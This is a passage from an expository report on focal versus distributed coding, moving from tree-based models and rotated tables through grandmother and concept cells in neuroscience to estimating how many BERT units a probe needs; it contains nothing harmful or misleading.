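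The most direct evidence comes from tables, where each column usually has its own meaning, such as age or weight. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared neural networks with methods that combine many decision trees. They used 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training examples from each in the main comparison, and the tree methods did better. They then randomly rotated the datasets with numerical columns, which mixed the columns together.

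The neural networks now did better than the trees. One of them, a ResNet, kept the same accuracy, as expected of a rotationally invariant learner. The other, a transformer that first processes each column separately, lost accuracy and fell below the ResNet. The losses were smaller when the researchers removed the less important half of the columns before rotating. This fits Ng's account, in which ignoring the axes does more harm as the number of irrelevant inputs grows.

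*ExcelFormer* (2023) repeated the test after adding as many columns of random noise as there were original columns, and again the tree-based models lost the most. *TabPFN* (2022) introduces a transformer for small tables and reports that, without rotation, useless columns reduced the accuracy of the transformer and of ordinary neural networks but hardly affected LightGBM, a tree method.

These experiments show what a learner can lose when it no longer has meaningful axes, but they don't show that hidden units are such axes. People choose a table's columns to record things they want to know, such as age or weight, whereas nobody chooses what a hidden unit will stand for.

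### One number to inspect or change

People can also use individual units to find features. If a network has a focal unit for praise, a researcher can sort 10,000 sentences by that unit's activation, read the top twenty and guess what the unit responds to, without labelling any sentences. If the network spreads the feature over 100 units, each is only weakly related to praise, and the top twenty sentences for any one unit will look like a mixture. The researcher then has to suspect that the feature exists, label some examples and train a probe.

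Once the probe has found the right direction, the difference is small. The weighted sum is a single number too, and one can sort sentences by it or apply a cut-off just as easily. A focal code therefore helps mostly with discovering features. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden vector as a few active entries in a much longer one, are an attempt to provide the same convenience when the units don't.)

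A feature on one unit is also easier to change. Turning "positive, present" into "negative, present" in the unrotated example only requires changing unit 1 from 1 to −1. In the rotated version, the vector must go from (1.41, 0) to (0, −1.41), so both units have to change. Setting only the first unit to 0 gives (0, 0), which removes the tense as well as the sentiment.

A low focality count isn't enough to make such changes safe, though. For example, the earlier unit that equals twice the sentiment plus the tense has the value 1 for "positive, present". Reversing its sign gives −1, the value for "negative, past", so the tense changes too. The unit must also be selective if changing it is to alter one feature and leave the others alone. Experiments are needed to check whether the network's output then changes as expected.

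### The case for mixing features

Some neuroscientists think that a code in which each unit carries one feature would be a poor basis for complex behaviour. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions, respond to combinations of things, such as a particular picture during a particular task. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, call this *mixed selectivity* and argue that it allows many more distinctions to be made by a linear readout, which a single downstream neuron could compute.

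Their central example is the "exclusive or" (XOR) problem. Suppose one unit is on when a sound is loud, another is on when a light is bright, and the readout should respond if exactly one of them is on. The units have weights w₁ and w₂, and the readout responds when the weights of the units that are on add up to more than a cut-off t. The readout must stay off when both units are off, so t can't be below 0. It must respond to each unit alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the readout also responds when both units are on, whatever weights and cut-off we choose.

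Now add a third unit that is on only when the sound is loud and the light is bright. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a cut-off of 0.5 solve the problem:

| Loud | Bright | Loud and bright | Weighted sum | Respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The first two units place the four situations at the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The third unit lifts one corner out of the square's plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron and a plane can separate any of them from the rest. This increases the number of yes/no assignments a linear readout can make to the four situations from 14 to all 16.

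The third unit helps only because it isn't a weighted sum of the other two. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *linear* mixing, in which a cell's response is a weighted sum of the variables, from *nonlinear* mixing, in which it isn't. Replacing a pure unit with a linearly mixed one may tilt the square but leaves it flat. A rotation is linear mixing, so the argument for mixed selectivity doesn't support a rotated code. A rotated code is harder to read one unit at a time and doesn't let a linear readout compute anything new.

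Nonlinear mixing doesn't have to make a code less focal, either. In the example, the units for loud and bright are still there, so each feature still has a focality count of 1. The conflict arises when mixed units replace pure ones, as they do in Thorpe's codes for sixteen coloured shapes. There are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to divide the objects into two classes. In the semi-local code, a weighted sum is a score for the colour plus a score for the shape. If more shapes pass the threshold in red than in green, then every shape that passes in green must also pass in red, which rules out almost nine-tenths of the divisions.

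| Code | Units | Units needed to read "red" | Divisions a linear readout can make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 4 | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | 1 | 6,902 |
| Highly distributed | 4 | 4 | 1,882 |

The local code, in which each unit stands for one combination of colour and shape, allows every division but is less focal for "red" than the semi-local code. The highly distributed code does badly on both measures, so mixing alone does not guarantee either property. Fusi and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions the activity patterns span. For two variables with k values each, pure units span at most 2k − 1 dimensions (counting one for the offset from zero), and nonlinearly mixed units span up to k². With four colours and four shapes, the limits are 7 and 16 dimensions.

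A more flexible code can make it harder to generalise to new combinations of features. If a linear readout learns to recognise "red" from circles, squares and triangles only, in the semi-local code it will also recognise a red star, because the same red unit is on. In the local code, the unit for red stars was never on during training, so the readout hasn't learned a weight for it. Tye and colleagues accept that mixing makes it harder to use regularities in new situations, and add that a brain couldn't have a cell for every possible mixture, because the number of mixtures grows combinatorially. Fusi and colleagues think brains should discard irrelevant variation before they mix what remains. In their example, a readout has to judge which of two sounds is louder from six noisy samples. It does better if the two responses are first reduced to the difference between them, a single number that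 makes the relevant feature focal.

Neurons in the brain still seem to mix features a great deal. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analyse more than 14,000 recorded units from 43 regions of the cortex. Only a few regions, all primary sensory areas, had cells that fell into distinct groups by what they encoded. A linear readout could make nearly the maximum number of distinctions in every region.

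### Losing a unit

An older objection to focal codes is that they are fragile. In the example with 100 normally distributed units, losing the informative unit reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, whereas losing any one of the rotated units reduces it only to 96.8%.

The focal code loses accuracy only if the unit carrying the feature fails. If one of the 100 units fails at random, the focal code has a 99% chance of losing nothing, and its expected accuracy is 99.5%. The rotated code loses 3.2 percentage points whichever unit fails, so the damage is predictable but larger on average. The two codes are equally robust to noise if every unit receives independent, normally distributed noise of the same size and the readout can use all the units, because rotation doesn't change the distribution of such noise.

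Redundancy protects a feature from the loss of a unit. If two copies of a focal unit carry the feature, it survives the failure of either one, and the focality count is still 1. However, the copies take up space that other features could use, and nonlinear mixing may use that space better. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes represent information more reliably and efficiently in general, including when the readout isn't linear.

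### Do disentangled codes help in practice?

The largest relevant experiments concern disentanglement, which overlaps with focality. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) trained 360 networks without labels to encode simple artificial images, in which factors such as shape, colour and size vary independently. They then trained 3,600 more networks to solve puzzles from these codes. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the network had to choose which of six candidates continued the pattern. Networks that used more disentangled codes learned from fewer examples.

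An earlier study by Locatello and colleagues had found no such benefit on a much simpler task, recognizing single factors. van Steenkiste and colleagues regard the two results as complementary. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment on one of the two image sets, using codes from a different training method, and also found a benefit only when there were few training examples. This is roughly what one would expect from Ng's analysis.

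It is doubtful that focality itself produced the benefit. Only two of the five disentanglement scores in the 2019 study mainly measure whether each factor depends on few units. The 360 codes also differed in more than their axes. Most of them reconstructed the images well, however, so the researchers think the differences came mainly from how each code stored the information. If the puzzle-solving networks begin with a fully connected layer and learn by plain gradient descent, rotating the codes would make no difference to them. Training each network again on a randomly rotated copy of its code would settle whether focality helped, as the rotated tables did for decision trees.

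The test would also be hard to extend to ordinary data. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy datasets with predefined factors.

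## Grandmother cells and the dispute over localist coding

Schütze and Scheible also wanted focal vectors for a biological reason. They wrote that focal representations are arguably closer to biological reality than broadly distributed ones, citing only a book chapter by Thorpe, who devised the coloured shapes. In *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, Thorpe asks whether a brain cell could respond only to one particular person or object, however that person or object appears. Neuroscientists call such a cell a *grandmother cell*. *Localist coding* is the more general scheme, in which each familiar thing has a dedicated cell or unit.

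Thorpe thinks such cells would have advantages. For example, a very selective cell might be almost silent most of the time, which could let it keep a visual memory for decades without reactivation. But the chapter only partly supports Schütze and Scheible. Thorpe accepts that a typical visual stimulus activates many millions of cells, and suggests that the cortical areas that send signals to the hippocampus may contain both highly distributed and highly localised codes.

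### Gnostic neurons and a joke about mothers

*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the idea to two independent sources. The serious one is a 1967 book by the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who proposed that single cells, which he called *gnostic* neurons, respond to complex things such as faces, hands and places. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells in successive visual areas respond to more and more specific patterns, and Konorski supposed that the series continues until a cell responds to a whole face. He also knew that damage to one part of the temporal lobe impairs visual recognition in monkeys, and that brain damage can leave people unable to recognise one kind of thing, such as faces.

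The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in about 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in a photograph, in a caricature or upside down. He destroys all of them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate, but he no longer remembers his own mother. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Because thousands of cells represent the mother, losing one or two would make no difference.

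Horace Barlow rejected grandmother cells in 1972 because he thought one cell could not represent all the aspects of something a person sees. He proposed that a small number of cells do so together. William James had imagined in 1890 a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached, and Barlow called his own cells *cardinal* cells because the church has more cardinals than popes. At the other extreme, Charles Sherrington had written in 1940 of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. In this report's terms, James guessed a focality count of one, Barlow a few and Sherrington a great many.

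In the early 1970s Gross and his colleagues, who knew Konorski's book, found cells in monkeys that responded selectively to hands and to faces. Konorski took this as confirmation. But even the most selective face cells usually also respond, more weakly, to a variety of other faces. Gross concludes that a group of cells that each come close to being grandmother cells may represent a particular grandmother.

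### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The best-known evidence comes from recordings that Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) made in eight patients whose epilepsy had not responded to drugs, reported in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began. This region includes the hippocampus and helps to form memories.

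Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. In a second session, held as soon as possible afterwards, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response. Over 21 such sessions they made 993 recordings, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells that they could not separate. In 132 of these recordings, the cell or group responded to at least one picture. Those cells and groups responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures.

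Quian Quiroga and colleagues called a response *invariant* if it occurred mainly, though not necessarily only, for different pictures of the same person or thing. To test for this, they compared the share of the person's pictures that produced firing above a cut-off with the share of all other pictures that did, and repeated this for every possible cut-off. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the probability that a random picture of the person produces more firing than a random picture of something else. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. A response counted as invariant if its area was larger than those for 99 random groups of the same number of pictures. Fifty-one of the 132 met this criterion.

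One cell in a patient's hippocampus fired about five spikes for photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and was nearly silent for most other pictures. The patient saw 87 pictures, seven of them of Aniston alone, and the area under the ROC curve was 1.00. The focality count for this feature and these pictures is therefore 1 for any required accuracy above 92%. Below that it is 0, because a classifier that always answers "not Aniston" is right for 80 of the 87 pictures.

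The perfect score depends on which photographs count as pictures of Aniston. The cell didn't respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted these among the other pictures. If they had counted them as pictures of Aniston, the score would have been lower.

A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. It did not respond to other women dressed as Catwoman. One group of cells responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. These responses seem to depend more on what the patient recognises than on what the picture looks like. Researchers now call such cells *concept cells*.

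Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, tested how complete the invariance is. In the visual cortex, differences in a cell's response help distinguish stimuli, but in the region they recorded from, they could use a cell's responses to tell apart different pictures of the same person in only a minority of cases.

*An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) describes another experiment, in which patients used these cells to control a display. Cerf and colleagues found four cells in each patient, each responding to a different image. The patient then saw two of the images overlaid and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. Every tenth of a second, a computer made one image clearer and the other fainter, depending on how fast the cells were firing. Patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or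 69%. One cell per image was evidently enough for a simple readout to work much of the time. The experiment did not test whether the cells responded to anything else.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found cells that each code for only one thing. Eight of the 51 invariant recordings showed responses to two different people or things. According to Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the researchers tested the Aniston cell again the next day with many more pictures related to Aniston, and it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker from *Star Wars* also responded to Yoda.

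### What one picture in a hundred can show

A few dozen pictures are a tiny sample of what a person knows. Suppose a patient recognises 10,000 things and researchers show 100 of them, chosen at random. A cell that responds to only one thing has a 1% chance of responding during the test. Cells that respond to more things are easier to find and often look just as selective.

| Things the cell responds to, out of 10,000 | Chance of exactly one response to 100 pictures | Chance of two or more responses | Share of responding cells with only one response |
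|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.4% | 96% |
| 50 | 31% | 9% | 77% |
| 100 | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 150 | 34% | 44% | 43% |

A cell that responds to ten things and fires during the test has a 96% chance of appearing to respond to only one. A cell that responds to 100 things is 37 times as likely to respond to exactly one picture as a cell that responds to only one thing.

In a study of monkeys, Young and Yamane found one cell among 850 that responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. Plaut and McClelland object to the study by asking what the other cells were for. A defender of localist coding could reply that they stand for faces the monkeys did not see in the test, but the selective cell might also have responded to some of those faces.

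In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used a cell's responses to a sample of pictures to estimate its *sparseness*, a, which is the fraction of all the things a person recognises that the cell responds to. An exclusive cell, which responds to only one of those things, would have a = 1/U, where U is the number of things. They first assumed that every value of a between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If a cell then responds to s of S pictures, the probability of each value is proportional to a^s(1−a)^(S−s). For one response in 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1% and has a mean of about 2%, far above the 0.01% of an exclusive cell when U is 10,000.

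They extended the method to all the cells in a session, including those that never responded, and applied it to 1,425 recordings from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The resulting distribution peaks at 0.23% and has a mean of 0.54%. They put the most likely range at 0.2% to 1%.

Two figures from this work appear often: each familiar thing activates about 2 in every 1,000 cells, and each cell responds to between 50 and 150 things. Plaut and McClelland quote them together, but they come from different points on the distribution. The first uses the peak, 0.23%, or a little over two million active cells if the region has about a billion. The second uses the mean, 0.54%, and assumes that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects. Using the peak for both figures would give about 23 to 69 things per cell, while using the mean for both would give about 5 active cells in 1,000 for each thing.

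We can use the same data to check Thorpe's objection that researchers find these cells too often. The average session had 42 recordings and 88 pictures. If each recording came from a cell that responded to only one of 10,000 things, about 0.37 cells would respond per session, or roughly one every three sessions. The actual average was 7.9. Researchers tend to choose pictures that the patient knows well, and familiar things may have more cells, but exclusive cells could explain the result only if almost a fifth of the cells were dedicated to the things in those 88 pictures.

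The estimate of a may also be too high because researchers chose familiar pictures and because they miss some cells. An electrode in the hippocampus may have more than a hundred cells within range, but researchers typically identify one to five of them, because most are silent throughout a session. Some of the silent cells may be extremely selective. For both reasons, Waydo and colleagues consider their estimate an upper bound on a.

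They also assume that all the cells are equally selective, but the data fit this assumption less well than they suggest. At 0.54%, their model predicts that about 16 recordings per session will respond, to a total of about 18 pictures. They found 7.9 recordings responding to 16.4 pictures. Fewer cells responded than predicted, but each responded to more pictures on average, as expected if cells vary in selectivity. If selectivity does vary, the average doesn't rule out a minority of exclusive cells.

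Bowers, a psychologist who defends grandmother cells, suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be views of the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the estimate concerns distinct things. If every cell responded to only one, a sparseness of 0.2% would mean that the person's world contained just 500 things, far fewer than an adult recognises. But Waydo and colleagues mention that these cells might instead keep track of what is recent or familiar. If such a memory system tracked a few hundred things at a time, each cell might respond to only one or a few of them.

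### What counts as one thing

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, Page (2017) restates a definition he first gave in 2000. A model is localist for a class of things, such as words or faces, if every familiar member of the class has at least one unit that responds maximally to it. Such a unit may also respond to other things. Page imagines a cell for his great-aunt that responds quite strongly to his grandmother, who looked similar, but hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. He also allows several units for each face, and distributed representations elsewhere in the model.

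Bowers's 2009 definition, which Roy quotes, is stricter because it requires each unit to stand for a single familiar thing and to play no direct part in representing others. The great-aunt cell's weaker response to the grandmother carries information about who is there, but the cell is still localist if that response plays no direct part in representing her, and only then.

Page's phrase "responds maximally" has two possible meanings, and they give different focality counts. It could mean that the cell responds more to its own person than to anyone else. A cut-off just below that highest response then picks out the person, so the count is 1. Or it could mean that, when the person appears, the cell is more active than all the other cells. Page uses both descriptions. The second allows a case like this:

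| Person shown | Cell A | Cell B |
|---|---|---|
| grandmother | 5 | 4 |
| great-aunt | 6 | 7 |
| stranger | 1 | 2 |

Cell A is more active than cell B only for the grandmother, so comparing the two cells identifies her. But each cell's response to her falls between its responses to the other two people, so no single cut-off on either cell separates her from them. A linear classifier therefore needs both cells to identify her.

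Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for" or "one thing". They think "codes for" most plausibly refers to where the system stores its knowledge, rather than which cells become active. In the reading model described earlier, both the letter units and the word unit respond to *time*, but without the word unit, the model no longer treats *time* as a word. The localist claim would then be about a single unit's connections, so recordings of selective activity would not test it directly.

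Plaut and McClelland object to "one thing" using the example of a slice of toast that Bowers might have eaten on a particular morning in 2009. He had never seen that slice before, so he can't have had a cell for it and must have recognised it through his experience of other toast. A localist could propose a cell for toast in general, but there are many kinds of bread and ways of toasting it. However finely the localist divides toast into kinds, some situation will require a finer distinction, and the cell will respond identically on both sides of it. The localist could instead give every remembered slice its own cell and let them all contribute to recognising the next one. Plaut and McClelland reply that many cells would then be recognising one object, which is no longer a localist code.

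Bowers replied in 2010, and repeats in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, that grandmother cells are a theory of how people recognise *familiar* things. McClelland needs a cell for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a cell for tulips in general is enough, and activity at lower levels of the visual system could account for how vivid and particular each tulip looks.

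Bowers's rule deals with the worry that the brain would run out of cells. It also offers a test of what counts as one thing, which is whether the person can identify it. But identification comes in degrees. Someone might distinguish two varieties of tulip correctly 70% of the time, and more often after a week of gardening. The rule doesn't specify when the second variety should get its own cell, so the objection about toast still has some force.

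People sympathetic to grandmother cells also disagree about how broad a "thing" can be. Roy counts cells that respond to whole categories, such as animals or houses, as grandmother cells, because they also represent a complex concept. The psychologist Max Coltheart, commenting on Bowers's article, argued that a grandmother is a single person and not a category, so a cell for a category is by definition not a grandmother cell. Under Roy's definition, one could still call the Aniston cell a grandmother cell by saying that it represents a pair of actresses from *Friends*. But if researchers may redefine the concept whenever a cell responds to something new, no recording could count against the theory.

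### A localist network that looks distributed

Some neuroscientists have argued that recordings from monkeys show directly that the brain uses distributed codes. In 1997 Rolls, Treves and Tovee measured how much the activity of face cells reveals about which face a monkey is looking at. One cell provided 0.33 bits and 14 cells provided 2.77, out of the 4.3 bits needed to identify one of the 20 faces in the experiment. The information grew almost in proportion to the number of cells, so the number of faces the cells could distinguish grew almost exponentially. Rolls and colleagues contrast this with grandmother cells, where the number of faces would grow only in proportion to the number of cells.

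Page tested this reasoning on a network he had built to be localist. He used 110 photographs of faces, each reduced to 50 numbers, and gave each photograph its own unit. Each unit's input was 2 minus the distance between the current photograph and its own, plus some noise. The units then competed, and the first to reach a fixed level of activity determined the network's answer. The network identified all 110 photographs correctly.

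He then analysed samples of up to 14 units as if he had recorded them from a monkey. He always left out the unit dedicated to a given face, because a researcher would be unlikely to record that one cell. The information still grew almost in proportion to the number of units, by 0.23 to 0.4 bits per unit. Abbott, Rolls and Tovee had earlier found 0.35 to 0.5 bits in the monkey data. By their reasoning, 100 units of Page's network could represent at least 150 million faces, and the network would count as highly distributed.

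The simulation works because the weaker responses are informative. A unit for one face responds more to similar faces than to different ones, so several such units together narrow down which face is present. The simulation shows that the growth of information in a small sample doesn't distinguish the two kinds of code, but it doesn't show that monkeys have localist face cells.

The same problem affects any attempt to measure focality in a brain, because a sample of cells gives an upper limit on the count but no useful lower limit. If one recorded cell is enough to recognise a face, the count for the whole region is also 1, at least for the pictures tested. But if the recorded cells can recognise the face only in combination, the region may still contain an unrecorded cell that could do it alone. Selectivity has the opposite problem, because a single response to a second person proves that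 a cell isn't exclusive, while exclusivity can't be proved however many pictures are tested.

In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) propose avoiding the argument over definitions by measuring how sparse a code is instead of assigning it to a category. They think that distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes lie on a continuum. They also doubt that the whole brain uses one scheme, and think current evidence suggests distributed codes in the primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas.

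Sparseness is easier to measure than exclusiveness, but it is a different property. Page calculated the sparseness of his localist network on two scales. On the first, where 1 means that each cell responds to a single thing and −1 means that every cell responds fully to everything, the network scored −0.23. On the second, Rolls and Treves had taken values above about 0.6 as a sign of a very distributed code, and the network scored 0.85.

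Sparseness doesn't determine the focality count either. In Thorpe's local code, each unit turns on for a sixteenth of the objects, and the count for "red" is four. The share rises to a quarter in the semi-local code, where the count falls to one, and to a half in the highly distributed code, where the count is four again.

Plaut and McClelland suggest measuring not only sparseness but also how unrelated the things are that a cell responds to, which they call *perplexity*. A cell that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow has low perplexity because the two are closely related. A cell in a rat's hippocampus may respond to one place in one box and an unrelated place in another, very similar box. That cell can have high perplexity even if it belongs to a very sparse code.

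### Faces as positions along axes

In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao published a study of face cells in monkeys, *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, that many people thought had ended the dispute. They described each human face as a point in a 50-dimensional space. According to Bowers, they found cells that each responded to a single dimension, and a pattern of activity across about 200 cells coded for each face. They found no cells that responded selectively to one person. Quian Quiroga wrote in a commentary that this might settle whether grandmother cells exist in the visual cortex.

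A cell of this kind cannot identify most people alone, because it responds identically to all faces at the same position along its axis, however much they differ in other ways. A face that is extreme along the axis might still be fairly easy to identify from that cell's response, but identifying a face near the average on every axis would require many cells.

Bowers objects that the monkeys did not know the faces. Proponents of grandmother cells do not expect a monkey to have a cell for a human stranger, or a person to have one for an unfamiliar monkey. Tsao had argued in an interview that the brain could not have a specialised cell for each of six billion people, but Bowers replies that the theory needs cells only for the people one knows. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale (2019) extend the objection to other studies,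 arguing that the main evidence against grandmother cells comes from tests with unfamiliar stimuli and is therefore irrelevant.

Simple geometry strengthens the objection. Suppose a cell stands for one familiar face, and its response falls by 1 for each unit of distance from that face, as in Page's network. Suppose also that the test faces are all unfamiliar and lie about 10 units away. Moving a test face one unit closer raises the response by 1. Moving it one unit to the side instead puts it √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05, units away, and lowers the response by only 0.05. Across these faces, the cell would appear to respond to position along a single axis. So a cell dedicated to a distant familiar face, perhaps that of another monkey, could look like one of Chang and Tsao's cells.

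To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would have to take faces that the monkeys know and vary them in small steps. If the cell stands for a known face, its response should peak at that face and fall in every direction. If the cell measures position along an axis, its response should keep rising beyond the known face. Page's preferred evidence for localist coding comes from a similar experiment with abstract patterns. Sakai, Naya and Miyashita trained monkeys to associate patterns in pairs, and in 1994 reported cells whose responses fell as the patterns moved away from the learned ones. But those cells responded to both members of a learned pair, so they were not exclusive to one pattern.

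Rossion and Taubert also reject grandmother cells, but they criticised Chang and Tsao's study on other grounds. They pointed out that a linear classifier may decode faces from cells that play no important part in recognising them. The same doubt applies to probes of artificial networks.

### Two claims in one dispute

Barwich, in *The Value of Failure in Science*, concludes that grandmother cells never became a successful idea, and describes how research moved on to sparse coding. Roy (2020) wrote a commentary under the same title to deny that the idea had failed. They are partly talking past each other, because "grandmother cell" combines a claim about focality with a claim about selectivity. The main positions differ more on the second:

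| Position | Cells needed to recognise a familiar person | How selective each cell is |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers | one | codes for that person only |
| Page | one, if each cell responds most to its own person | may respond to many others, less strongly |
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | very few | highly selective, but not exclusive |
| Plaut and McClelland | no fixed number | most cells help to represent many things |
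| Chang and Tsao | many, for most faces | responds to one axis that all faces share |

The recordings from the medial temporal lobe support low counts much better than they support exclusive cells. Suppose a person recognises 10,000 things and each cell responds with perfect reliability to a random 54 of them, matching the estimate of 0.54%. Suppose one of the cells that respond to Aniston is tested on pictures, half of her and half of other things chosen at random. The cell responds to every picture of Aniston and to about 0.5% of the others, so its response correctly classifies 99.7% of the pictures. M_0.99 is therefore 1, even though the cell responds to 53 other things.

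A second Aniston cell removes almost all the remaining errors. On average, two such cells both respond to only about 0.3 things besides Aniston. With millions of cells to choose from, some pair will have nothing else in common, and a classifier that requires both to respond will make no mistakes, so M_1.00 is 2. The code is therefore about as focal as it could be, even though each cell is far from exclusive to Aniston.

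A concept cell could also be selective without being focal, like the earlier unit for Paris. If half of the Aniston pictures in this test showed her with Brad Pitt, a cell that responded only when she appeared alone would classify just 75% of the pictures correctly.

Real concept cells probably overlap more than the random ones in this calculation. If the cells that respond to Aniston also tend to respond to Kudrow, adding a second cell will often not distinguish the two actresses, and a reliable readout may need a cell that responds to only one of them.

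## Counting the dimensions a classifier needs

Researchers who record from a brain see only a small sample of its cells. In an artificial network they can read every unit, so in principle they could find the exact focality count by training a classifier on every possible set of units, but there are too many sets to try. The language model BERT represents each word with 768 units, and the table shows how long a search would take at a hundred classifiers per second.

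| Units in the set | Number of sets | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 8 seconds |
| 2 | 294,528 | 49 minutes |
| 3 | 75,202,816 | 9 days |
| 10 | about 2 × 10²² | about 6 trillion years |

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that finding the best subset of units is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of units.

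Small values of M are still easy to check. To see whether M is 1, one sorts the examples by a unit's activation, slides a cut-off along the sorted list while counting errors, and repeats this for the other 767 units. Testing every pair is also feasible if the classifier is simple. For larger sets, researchers use approximate searches, which can overestimate M but not underestimate it. If a search finds a set of 12 units that reaches the required accuracy, M is at most 12, but it could be lower because the search may have missed a smaller set.

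### Adding one unit at a time

The usual approximation is *greedy* selection, which starts with the best single unit and repeatedly adds the unit that helps most alongside those already chosen. Choosing 50 of 768 units this way takes 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues round up to 768 × 50 = 38,400. That is too many if each probe is a neural network that must be trained separately.

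Greedy selection can also miss the smallest set. Suppose the feature y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and n and e are independent noise from a standard normal distribution.

| Unit | Value | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | y + 2n | 69% |
| B | n | 50% |
| C | y + 0.8e | 89% |

Unit B contains only the noise that obscures the feature in unit A. Subtracting 2B from A therefore gives y exactly, and M_0.95 is 2. The greedy method starts with C, the best single unit, and then adds A, which raises the accuracy to 91%. It reaches 100% only when it adds B, so it gives a count of 3.

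### Probes that need training only once

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reduced the cost with a probe that they fit once to the whole vector and then cut down to any subset. For each value v of the feature, such as past or present tense, they describe the hidden vectors h by a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v:

N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) = |2πΣ_v|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ (h − μ_v)ᵀ Σ_v⁻¹ (h − μ_v))

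If p(v) is how often each value occurs, Bayes' rule gives the probability of v for a new vector:

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_w p(w) N(h; μ_w, Σ_w)

where the sum runs over all possible values w. To get the probe for a subset, one deletes the other units' entries from each mean and their rows and columns from each covariance matrix. What remains is exactly the distribution of the units in the subset. In the example above, the mean for y = 1 is (1, 0, 1), and the covariance matrix has rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.64). Deleting unit B leaves a mean of (1, 1), variances of 4 and 0.64, and no covariance. The greedy search still has to evaluate thousands of subsets, but it no longer has to train anything.

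Each value has its own covariance matrix, so the boundary between two values can be a curve. Using one unit, this probe could pick out the medium-sized objects from the earlier example, which a single cut-off can't do. Its weakness is that it assumes activations follow a normal distribution, and some units' activations clearly don't.

Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, avoid that assumption. They train one linear probe on many random subsets, setting the units outside each subset to zero, so that the same weights have to work for any selection. Formally, they treat the subset S as a hidden variable and average over it:

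p(v | h) = Σ_S p(S) p(v | h_S)

With 768 units this sum has 2⁷⁶⁸ terms, so the method approximates it with five sampled subsets at a time. One version includes each unit independently, with its own probability. Another, called conditional Poisson sampling, first draws the size of the subset and then its members. Both versions also learn which units to include more often.

To compare probes, they measured how much of the uncertainty about a feature each one removed. If past and present tense are equally common, the uncertainty is one bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 90% leaves −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, of uncertainty, so its *normalised mutual information* is 0.85. A probe that scores 0 predicts no better than the frequencies of the values alone, and one that gives wrong answers high probabilities can score below 0. The table gives average scores on random subsets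 of multilingual BERT's units, for 29 combinations of a language and a grammatical property.

| Probe | 10 units | 50 units | 250 units | all 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Normal distributions | −0.15 | −1.20 | −61.70 | −1,067 |
| Linear, trained only on the whole vector | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.78 |

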